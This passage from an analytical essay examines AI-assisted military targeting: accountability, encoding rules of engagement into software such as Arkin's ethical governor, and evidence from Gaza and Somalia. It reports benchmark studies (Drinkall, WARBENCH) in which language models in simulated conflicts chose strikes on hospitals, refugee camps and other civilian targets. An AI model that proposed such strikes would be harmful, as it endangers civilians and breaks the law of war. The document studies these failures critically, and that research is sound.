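This could happen, since courts rarely review targeting decisions, which leaves military practice to set the standard. But the standard does not have to move in that direction. The phrase "in the attacker's circumstances" should not cover haste that the attacker chose. A ship's captain facing an incoming missile has ninety seconds because of the enemy, while a headquarters with a list of 1,000 buildings has 45 seconds for each because somebody decided to strike them all by tomorrow. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser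 to the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the issue is "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors". How much allowance a commander gets should depend on whether the commander could avoid the haste.

Better software can also make the standard stricter. West argues that the duty of precaution requires commanders to use a tool where feasible if their state has one that improves its knowledge of a target or the likely civilian harm, but bars them from relying on a tool that does the task worse than the available staff. On this view, once software can compare ten years of images of a building in a few seconds, a commander who skips the comparison is no longer acting reasonably. But finding out whether a tool is better requires local testing, which forces in a hurry tend to omit.

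### Whether responsibility disappears

Suppose the fuel depot on the coast had become a bus garage and the strike killed twelve mechanics. A contractor built the ranking model, a clerk failed to update the record, an analyst accepted the nomination, a lawyer cleared it on the stated facts, an officer approved it and a pilot released the bomb. Each can blame someone else. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI makes such cases worse by spreading out and hiding the ways people came to know things. They claim that legal responsibility becomes harder to attribute, not that it vanishes.

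West thinks the fear of an "accountability gap" is overblown. Many people help make and fire any modern weapon, and commanders have always answered for decisions based on other people's work. West judges commanders by whether they reasonably understood how the system worked, authorised it for its intended use and in line with the law, and did what the law requires when something went wrong. A commander who fails on any of these is liable if a war crime follows. If the commander met all three conditions, an investigation may still find that a manufacturer, programmer or operator acted with intent, recklessness or negligence. A pure malfunction with no human fault is not a war crime, whether or not AI was involved.

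West is right that the approver remains responsible, because approving a strike is a decision. A software recommendation may explain that decision, but it doesn't transfer it to the software. Responsibility can mean a duty to answer for a strike, exposure to military discipline, or criminal guilt. Using AI leaves the first two largely intact. But criminal guilt usually requires intent or knowledge, as the legal debate over Minab showed, and an approver who saw a high score and a file with no obvious problems may have had neither. This problem existed before AI, but software that turns old records into files with no obvious problems will create more such cases.

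An inquiry also risks blaming the wrong person. The officer who had 45 seconds did not choose the tempo, the staffing or the software. A general who assigned ten people to approve 1,000 targets shaped all the other decisions, and could foresee that some checks would not happen. The duty of precaution covers those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so an inquiry has grounds to start with the general. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* makes a related demand, that senior officers who accept the risk must understand how accurate any automated proportionality assessment is.

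Software could make the tracing easier. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to CSIS. Reconstructing a decision from those systems, along with phone calls and printouts, must have been slow. A single platform could record the model version, the data it used, what appeared on the screen, who clicked and how long they looked. The Cove suggests that after each AI-derived strike, units record which model was used, its confidence score and the evidence used to verify the target.

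A log of when each alert appeared, when the officer approved the strike, and who bypassed any warning would settle some disputes. An approval three seconds after the alert would show that nobody had checked anything. A gap of 45 seconds would prove much less, since the officer may have been studying the image or answering the phone. A short written reason for each approval would help more, if officers had time to write one and did not paste in the same sentence every time.

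A log is also useful only to people who have access to it. The United States drafted a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and 54 states had endorsed it by September 2024. Under the declaration, as West quotes it, systems should be "auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The declaration is not legally binding, and the quoted wording does not mention courts, legislators or the families of the dead. Investigators inside a military could therefore know who approved a strike and why, while everyone outside still had to rely on anonymous officials for this information.

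## Writing rules of engagement into software

An approver with 45 seconds for each target has no time to reread the rules of engagement. Software could test each target against the rules and withhold any recommendation that broke one, so the rules would limit what the software recommends as well as what people do with it. This would work only for the parts of the rules that a programmer can turn into conditions a computer can test.

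### Which rules translate well

Rules based on lists, zones and dates are the easiest to write into software. A computer can reliably check whether coordinates lie inside a boundary, whether a bomb is on the permitted list, or whether a site is on the no-strike list. Numerical limits such as casualty cut-off values are also easy to test, because the software only compares two numbers, but somebody has to estimate the expected deaths first. Evaluative terms such as "hostile intent", "feasible" and "excessive" are hard to encode because they call for a judgement about particular circumstances, and no sensor measures them.

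Engineers who write specifications for driverless cars have the same difficulty. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that the Highway Code would still be ambiguous if "driver" were replaced with "autonomous system". The company Mobileye wrote its own interpretation of "reasonable care", summarised in five rules. Other researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to formalise some German traffic rules, including one against endangering the traffic behind when changing lanes to overtake. In both cases, somebody had to decide what counted as care or danger before a computer could test for it. Speeds and braking distances supply much of the answer for cars, but no similar measurement shows how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a fuel depot.

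### One rule as seven conditions

Suppose the commander on the coast issues this rule: "Until 20 March, units may attack fuel stores used by the missile brigade inside Zone Blue, with guided bombs of up to 250 kilograms. They may not attack within 300 metres of a no-strike site, or if they expect to kill more than two civilians or cause harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage."

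| Part of the rule | What the software tests | What a person has to find first |
|---|---|---|
| Until 20 March | The planned time is no later than midnight on 20 March | Nothing |
| Guided bombs of up to 250 kilograms | The weapon is on the permitted list | Nothing |
| Inside Zone Blue | The coordinates lie within the boundary | That the coordinates belong to the intended site |
| 300 metres from no-strike sites | The distance to every listed site is at least 300 metres | That the list includes every protected place nearby |
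| No more than two civilian deaths | The estimate is two or less | How many people are there at that hour |
| Fuel stores used by the brigade | A named analyst has recorded current military use within the past 72 hours | That the site holds fuel and the brigade still uses it |
| Harm not excessive | The approver has recorded a finding for this strike | What the strike would achieve, and whether that is worth the expected harm |

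The software can check only the date and weapon conditions without relying on someone's earlier work. For the last two conditions, it checks only whether a named person has made a finding, not whether the rule is satisfied. This is still useful because anyone who skips the question leaves a gap in the record.

The program should combine the conditions as follows:

- If any condition is false, it blocks the recommendation.
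- If none is false but at least one is unknown, it sends the question to a person.
- If all seven are true, it lets the recommendation through.

The programmer has to distinguish "false" from "unknown". Many database searches treat a missing entry as false, so "the list shows no school within 300 metres" becomes "there is no school within 300 metres". The result can also depend on where the programmer measures from. If a clinic is 340 metres from the centre of a depot but 260 metres from its fence, a strike on the depot passes the 300-metre test only when the distance is measured from the centre. The commander and the lawyer should make that choice, but they may not know that the programmer has already made it.

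Suppose the depot has become a bus garage where twelve mechanics work. It is still in Zone Blue, and a bus garage isn't normally on a no-strike list. A casualty estimate based on the few people expected at a fuel depot could still be below two deaths. Only the check for current military use would be likely to stop the strike, and only if the analyst looked at the site instead of copying the old entry.

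### The ethical governor

The best-known early proposal of this kind is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose team built a prototype with US Army funding. The governor sits between an autonomous weapon's control system and its weapons, and it withholds lethal action unless certain constraints are met. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as generally credited with being the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

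The prototype stored the law of war in a long-term memory and the rules of engagement for each mission in a short-term memory. Two people had to agree to any change to the long-term memory. Every constraint had a plain-language description, a switch to turn it on or off, and a logical formula. One formula prohibited an attack if the program had identified a target and the target was near a cultural landmark.

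Before allowing an attack, the governor went through four steps:

1. It checked that the certainty of the identification exceeded a threshold set before the mission.
2. It checked that no prohibition applied.
3. It checked that at least one rule required an attack, since permission alone was not enough.
4. It searched through weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm, and blocked the attack if even that was too harmful for the importance of the target.

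In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although people in the taxi might die.

The program decided whether the harm was acceptable by using a table with five grades of military importance and four levels of collateral damage. It allowed low damage at grade two and high damage at grade five. The researchers called the values hypothetical, but any real version would need similar ones. The legal comparison between harm and advantage would then consist of 20 answers that somebody had filled in before the mission. Dorsey's objection to casualty cut-off values could also be made to this table.

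*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the more basic problem that a person or machine must classify the situation before any coded rule can apply. If a governor mistakes mourners for soldiers, it will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong people. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. The critique also accepts that machines may one day classify better than soldiers do, as they already outperform most experts in some areas of medicine, so it objects only to relying on the governor before anyone has shown that its inputs are good.

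Operators could override the governor, but doing so would send a message to military lawyers for review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever planned to use the design. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback". He later adapted the governor to monitor how caregivers interact with patients who have Parkinson's disease.

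In decision support, a governor would keep a target off a screen rather than stop a weapon from firing. Blocking a lawful target by mistake would therefore matter little, provided that staff could see what the software had blocked and why. If they couldn't, the governor would shape the target list without anyone noticing, much as a ranking does.

### Newer designs

The most ambitious recent proposal comes from Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. A planner would write a mission plan in the ordinary format and attach a testable condition to each relevant paragraph. A component that the AI system could not bypass would check every action before it was taken and allow it, deny it or escalate it to a named officer. For some classes of attack, several officers would have to agree separately. The system would record each verdict, the version of the rules and the data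 behind it.

The design would also reject intelligence whose origin or integrity it could not verify. This guards against forged intelligence but not outdated intelligence, so the Minab entry, a genuine but outdated record, could have passed. Blycha and colleagues illustrate the mission plan with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They list empirical validation as an open question and disclose patent applications covering the architecture.

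In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) tested a working system, though only in simulation. The system controls drones and ground robots at a checkpoint with four gates. It keeps its rules in a file and retrieves the three that best match each command. It passes these to a language model, which writes a plan. The same model, with different instructions, then judges the plan.

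The researchers gave four small models ten commands each. One command was to send everything to the east gate, although a rule required at least one drone or robot at every gate. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten commands, taking 4.17 seconds on average, while Qwen-2.5-7B failed every test involving policy limits or several events at once. Ten successes are too few to establish reliability, and one of the two success measures was the judging model's own verdict. The retrieval step is a larger weakness because it compares wording. A command about a lorry might not retrieve a rule about medical transport, and that rule would then reach neither the planner nor the judge.

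Using a language model as the judge also changes who makes the evaluative findings. In the seven-condition example, a person has to decide whether harm is excessive. A model could fill in that answer too, and the record would still look complete. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that language-model agents attract armed forces because they show initiative and interpret situations, and that these same qualities displace human judgement wherever the agents operate. The argument is strongest for evaluative terms such as "excessive".

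Other software generates whole courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose combining rule-based programs with learning systems. Staff can follow the reasoning of rule-based programs, while learning systems adapt better but are harder to interpret. They note that few public evaluations of complete systems exist because of secrecy.

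Generating many plans makes a numerical limit easier to pass by accident. Suppose that 20 versions of a strike would each really exceed the limit on civilian deaths, but each estimate has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly falling below it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Errors about the same site are usually correlated, so the real figure would probably be lower. Still, a program searching for a plan that passes will tend to find the plans with the most optimistic estimates, so analysts should make a new estimate for the plan it selects.

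### How language models behave without such checks

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how often off-the-shelf language models choose unlawful targets. In each simulated air conflict, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

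Drinkall defined a violation as any strike on one of five purely civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital or a residential city. Drinkall separately counted strikes on five dual-use targets, such as bridges and power facilities, because those strikes can be lawful.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one violation | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
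| Average strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these figures on a few historical attacks of each type, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

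With six countries making three choices in each of 14 turns, a simulation contains up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's strikes on civilian targets were only about 1.4 per cent of its choices. That is still alarming, because users should be able to rely on planning software not to propose bombing a refugee camp. But the set-up may have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half the available actions were attacks. The study also had no human players for comparison, and its models acted as governments instead of advising a targeting staff. A fixed list of forbidden target types would have blocked every violation counted in the study, so the results support encoding at least the simplest rules.

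*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026, though stronger ones have appeared since. Its 136 scenarios were based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. A model's score was the share of legal constraints that its plans respected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0. Three small models suitable for a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent, and compressing them to save memory reduced their scores further. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent.

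The better models mostly made mistakes in borderline cases, such as misjudging proportionality, while the small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas. A list of protected sites would catch many of the small models' errors but few of the better models'. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Contradictory intelligence made their plans much worse. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the facts with conflicting reports, the best model's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 out of 1. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict.

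*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of the rules with 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from about 81 to 95 per cent. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer only restates the proportionality rule. A model can answer it correctly without being able to judge whether an actual attack is proportionate.

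### Whether encoding the rules is worth it

The first argument for encoding rules of engagement is consistency, since a program applies the same boundary to every target at any hour. It can also record each check, which would help an inquiry establish who made a finding and which version of the order applied. Lawyers could test a draft rule against past strikes before issuing it to see whether it blocks too much or too little.

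Li and colleagues provide some evidence that explicit conditions help even with legal judgements. They had language models assess plans in 27 scenarios, with and without checklists written by military lawyers. On average, the models agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time with a checklist and 71.1 per cent without one. With a checklist, they also wrongly judged fewer lawful plans to be unlawful. The improvement is clear, but the sample is small, and a checker that is right 88.9 per cent of the time would still give about 111 wrong verdicts on 1,000 targets.

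A wrong input is the most serious problem because it can pass every check. The new tests of intelligence in Maven address this more directly than any encoded rule of engagement does and would have to come first.

Rules can also change faster than software. Suppose the commander narrows the coastal order at midnight so that it covers only the brigade's officers. Staff can read the new order in a minute, but the database may have no field for rank, and engineers may need until noon to add and test the condition. Until then, the program would pass targets that the order forbids. Blycha and colleagues would send out new versions centrally and let old ones expire, which helps distribute new rules but not translate them into code. It would be safer to block the whole affected category as soon as an order changes, until a lawyer has approved the new condition. Commanders would dislike the delay,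 and some would ask for an override.

The last objection is that an officer who sees a green light marked "complies with rules of engagement" has less reason to ask whether the building is still a depot, although the light may mean only that no condition came out false. None of these studies measures this effect in a headquarters, but people in the drone-strike experiments often gave up correct judgements after random advice, which suggests that the effect could be large. Designers could replace the green light with a list of failed conditions, findings still needed, and the name and date behind each finding already made. An officer would then see, for example, "military use: confirmed from a 2016 record".

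## Whether the software or looser rules account for civilian harm

A program that applied an order perfectly would still let through every strike that the order allows. In both Gaza and Somalia, armed forces reportedly loosened their rules in the same period as they brought in targeting software, so it is hard to tell which change led to the civilian deaths that followed. There are three main explanations:

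- The software causes the harm. It mistakes civilians for fighters, and it works so fast that people miss the mistakes.
- The rules cause the harm. They permit attacks on more people, or more bystander deaths in each attack, and the software only helps a force carry out those attacks faster.
- The two multiply each other, so that each does more harm in combination than it would alone.

Suppose the force on the coast makes 100 strikes a month, with an average of 0.2 civilian deaths per strike. Software then doubles the number of strikes, and looser rules triple the deaths per strike.

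| Civilian deaths a month | Strict rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 100 × 0.6 = 60 |
| With software | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |

The software alone adds 20 deaths a month and the looser rules alone add 40, but together they add 100. The remaining 40 deaths occur only because the force made both changes, and no amount of data could divide them between the two. Withdrawing the software alone would still prevent 60 deaths a month, and restoring the strict rules alone would prevent 80.

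### What evidence would separate the explanations

If the software causes the harm, deaths per strike should rise when a force adopts it under unchanged rules, and many of the dead are likely to be people the force mistook for fighters. If looser rules cause the harm, deaths should rise when the rules loosen, with or without the software, and many of the dead are likely to be bystanders whose deaths the staff had forecast and accepted. If each increases the other's effect, the same software should do much more harm in a force with loose rules than in one with strict ones.

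The best evidence would be a record of each strike showing whether software proposed the target, which rules applied, how many civilian deaths the staff expected and how many occurred. Deaths that nobody forecast would suggest an error, though perhaps a human one, like the outdated record at Minab. A military could also give the software to some units before others, then compare units with and without it that work under the same orders.

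No military appears to have published data of this kind, and the United States rarely discloses even which strikes involved AI. It did so after striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Airwars reports that Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped to identify the targets. This was apparently the US military's first public statement about using AI in individual strikes, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

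### Gaza and the Dahiya doctrine

Nadibaidze and colleagues attribute civilian harm mainly to rules and institutions. They argue that armed forces do not adopt targeting software ready-made, because people choose what a system looks for and how to use it, and they make those choices within existing doctrine and rules of engagement. In their view, the deaths and destruction in Gaza resulted from the way people used the tools in a setting that included a permissive doctrine and, after October 7, 2023, looser rules, rather than from the tools' outputs or technical characteristics.

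Their evidence includes the Dahiya doctrine, named after a Beirut suburb that Israel bombed heavily in its 2006 war with Hezbollah. They describe it as the deliberate use of disproportionate force, such as destroying a whole village because rockets came from it. They write that the Israeli military has repeatedly acknowledged the doctrine and has followed it in Gaza since 2008. They also cite a UN figure of as many as 742 people killed in their homes during the seven-week Gaza war of 2014, long before the reported mass use of Lavender. In October 2023 an Israeli military spokesman said, "right now we're focused on what causes maximum damage".

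This account is open to several objections. It relies heavily on an opinion article in the *Guardian* and an article from TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, and its footnote for the 742 deaths cites a UN report on Syria. The doctrine is best known from an Israeli general's public remarks about Lebanon in 2008, and targeting staff do not necessarily follow a threat meant to deter an enemy. "Disproportionate" force may have meant force much stronger than the enemy's attack, and the law does not forbid that in itself. Some of the destruction in Gaza may have had other causes, such as Hamas's tunnels under residential areas.

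The argument that looser rules account for civilian harm does not depend on the Dahiya doctrine. Orders reported from October 2023 made every Hamas fighter a target at home and allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter. These orders are more specific than the doctrine and closer in time to the strikes.

If the officers' accounts are right, bombing junior militants at home on this scale required both the software and the looser rules. Under the earlier rules, the army attacked only senior operatives at home, so it would have had little use for most of the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked. Under the new rules but without the software, its staff could have prepared far fewer such attacks. Nadibaidze and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the harm did not come from the tools' outputs. They come close to recognizing the combined effect when they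 warn that generating targets at unprecedented speed can have severe effects if the rules permit many civilian deaths.

The overall death toll can't settle whether the software or looser rules account for civilian harm. The cited figure of 41,020 deaths by September 2024 is described as civilian, but it came from Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters. The toll also doesn't show which strikes began with a software recommendation.

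### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi tried to measure the effect more directly in Somalia, where Maven reportedly arrived at an airbase used by US special forces in December 2017. In an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

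| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from there being more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

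The change in the risk per strike may also be due to chance. The earlier rate of one in seven represents about 9 strikes, and the later rate of one in five represents about 31. With numbers this small, a gap this large would appear about one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

The argument against the software therefore depends mainly on whether Maven raised the number of strikes. Maven was partly intended to do so, and Shabibi notes that the increase in strikes is consistent with that purpose. But President Trump had lifted the near-certainty standard for part of Somalia in March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived. Around the same time, the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

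Strikes increased before the Maven software arrived. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* includes the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's total. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year. Civilians also reportedly died under the looser rules before Maven could have played a part. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports Amnesty International's allegation that US strikes in October and November 2017 killed two people near a road and three men sleeping under a tree. US Africa Command, which oversees operations in Somalia, rejected Amnesty's conclusions.

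The period before Maven thus includes about nine months under the looser rules. A better comparison would be between those months and the ones that followed, when the rules were similar and the main difference was the software. The reported totals do not separate those nine months from the rest of the period before Maven.

Later years offer another test, because the rules changed again while the military kept expanding its use of Maven. The United States carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 but only 51 in President Biden's four years, according to Common Dreams. After Trump returned to office and lifted restrictions on strikes outside declared war zones, the number reached 124 in 2025 (DeCamp (2026), *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*). There were at least 104 more in 2026 by December 1 (DeCamp (2026), *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia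 This Year*). The number of strikes rose and fell with policy while the technology kept improving, which is fairly good evidence that the rules and the priorities behind them drove the number of strikes. It isn't proof, because the fighting on the ground and the number of US troops also changed, and strike counts don't measure how many civilians died in each strike.

The data are also uncertain. A UN analysis described by Horn Diplomat counted 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 and classed only 14 as US-supported, while Airwars attributes 64 to US forces over a similar period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that so many forces operate there that it is risky to infer an American role. The death counts probably include some weak claims. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to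 167 civilian deaths since 2007 for its better-sourced cases, but Shabibi's minimum figures total 104 for just four years. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths.

Maven's early performance could support either explanation. The first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. Software this inaccurate could lead to deaths if people trusted it, but it is hard to see how it could have driven a large increase in strikes.

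One strike shows that an error can fall within the rules of engagement. On April 1, 2018, a US drone killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, as the Pulitzer Center (2023) recounts. A secret US investigation attributed the attack to faulty intelligence and to rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. But it concluded that the strike "complied with the applicable rules of engagement", according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. Maven had arrived four months earlier, but these findings concern human errors. Critics expect haste and misidentification from software, but here a human team was responsible for both.

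Shabibi acknowledges it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He also finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Both statements seem fair, although a modest improvement could easily go undetected in data this rough. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reported answer included no figures.

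### US rules and staffing since 2025

Since 2025, the United States has loosened its rules and cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told ProPublica that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets (Allam). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth advocates "maximum lethality" and has dismissed "stupid rules of engagement", according to Common Dreams.

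The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme largely stopped without being formally closed. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly completed seven of the programme's 11 objectives by February 2025. That month, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the steering committee had stopped meeting and many specialists had left. The Army had also stopped paying for a database of civilian harm and for instructors for "red teams", which challenge a plan's assumptions and look for mistaken identifications.

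The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* estimates that about a tenth of the programme's staff remain across the military. The cuts also removed specialists from the teams that develop targets for strikes, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Luján's office (2026).

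Most commanders had wanted to keep more staff. Hegseth offered them a choice between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. The Advocate, citing a memo seen by ProPublica, reports that nine chose the 65 per cent cut, the option that preserved the most. Two others rejected all three options, and Central Command pressed to keep its full team of 16, according to the memo.

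The under secretary for policy told the Inspector General that the department was complying with the law because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the centre still had full-time staff. He also said that the centre and its policy needed to reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Inspector General rejected the legal argument because the law assigns specific tasks to both the official and the centre.

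A better military argument for looser rules is that waiting for approval can let an enemy escape and kill people later, and that a longer war may kill more civilians than a shorter, more violent one. This is a serious reason to let lower-ranking officers approve some strikes, but a poor reason to remove the people who check whether a target matches its description in the file. Joint Staff and command officials made a similar point to the Inspector General, warning that misidentified targets waste munitions and lead to failed strikes.

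The effects of these changes are difficult to measure. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that more than 140 of them died in two attacks in Yemen. Because those two attacks caused more than nine-tenths of the acknowledged deaths, yearly totals are a poor guide to causes. An investigator would learn more by asking who proposed the two targets, what the staff expected to happen, and which rule allowed the attacks.

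Just Security argues that losing teams that mapped where civilians were makes commanders more likely to rely on outdated data, which is the kind of error under investigation after Minab. That is plausible, but the Minab record was already wrong in 2023 and 2024, when the programme was growing. A full team at Central Command might have caught the mistake before the war, but nobody can show that it would have.

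The cuts have also made the causes harder to study. The database, which would have held standardised reports of civilian harm, was due to start in October 2025. In May 2026, Central Command's chief said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents there. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. That November, a US strike on the Somali town of Jamaame killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to a *Guardian* investigation summarised in *Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations*. The military acknowledged strikes in the area but did not admit causing civilian casualties.

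### The case that AI protects civilians

People kill civilians by mistake because they are tired, confuse two places, or have more video than anyone could watch. Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen for *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) to find out what caused the harm and where AI might prevent it. In one incident, a pilot linked a report of a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. Software does not get tired, and it could check that the coordinates in the report match the place the pilot is aiming at, count people going into a building, and search every available video feed for children.

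The software could also help outside the moment of attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe systems that could analyse satellite images to warn civilians in time to flee, or estimate the damage a strike would do to a power plant. They quote the ICRC's view that faster and broader analysis of information "may enable better decisions" and reduce the risk to civilians. Many of Maven's operators wanted it to help protect civilians, according to an interview with Katrina Manson reposted by TechYes.

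The evidence for these benefits mostly concerns what software could do. Lewis and Ilachinski's study shows that many deaths had causes a program might address, but it did not test such a program in combat. The Intercept reports that an AI assistant built by the Center of Excellence cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. That is a large saving for a team with few people left, but the reported result does not include a comparison of the assessments' accuracy.

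In some older figures, people identify targets more accurately than software. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a 2024 Bloomberg report in which human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Maven, or 30 per cent on a cloudy or snowy day. Current software is probably much better, but there seems to be no comparable public test of it.

The blogger benvanroo rightly argues in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran* that if AI could prevent the next Minab, refusing to measure whether it does also leads to civilian deaths. This argument applies to critics who would reject the software without a trial, but even more to a military that stopped building its database of civilian harm.

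Better information about civilians protects them only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the staff expect a strike to kill three bystanders, and new software correctly raises the estimate to 12. If the rules limit expected civilian deaths to five, the commander must cancel the strike or refer it to a higher authority, but if the limit is 20, the strike can go ahead as planned.

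## Proposals to change the rules

Better forecasts cannot protect bystanders from a strike that the rules allow. Protecting them requires changing the rules or the process around them. Lawyers, officials and campaigners disagree about whether armed forces should follow their current rules more strictly, add to them, or stop using AI to recommend targets until better rules exist.

### The case for enforcing existing rules

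The duties to verify targets, take precautions and avoid excessive harm apply whether a target came from an analyst, an informer or a program, and a commander is accountable for the strike in each case. The reported failures at Minab also happened despite reviews and warnings already in place, and a force that ignores its existing checks might well ignore new ones.

Lawyers have defended parts of this position. West thinks ordinary command responsibility can cover AI, and Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, argued that a legal presumption of civilian status is unnecessary. Senior US officials have talked more about speed. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). He later told a Senate hearing that AI gave US forces an advantage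 in "targeting cycles" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

Minab was largely a failure to use existing checks, but some of those checks are weak even when everyone follows them. US target vetting is optional, reviews held every three to five years can leave a school unnoticed for most of that time, and an officer cannot tell from the word "feasible" whether 20 seconds is enough. The bypassed warnings also suggest that some rules should be harder to bypass.

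### The case for additions

Human Rights Watch wrote *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) for UN discussions in Geneva that June. The briefing calls for new rules and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions. Systems would have to be reliable, explainable and traceable. They could not use unreliable data or data gathered in violation of human rights, and their speed and scale would have to stay "within the cognitive capacities of users". Human Rights Watch also wants each state to set out in its doctrine how it will maintain the standard of civilian protection when it uses AI.

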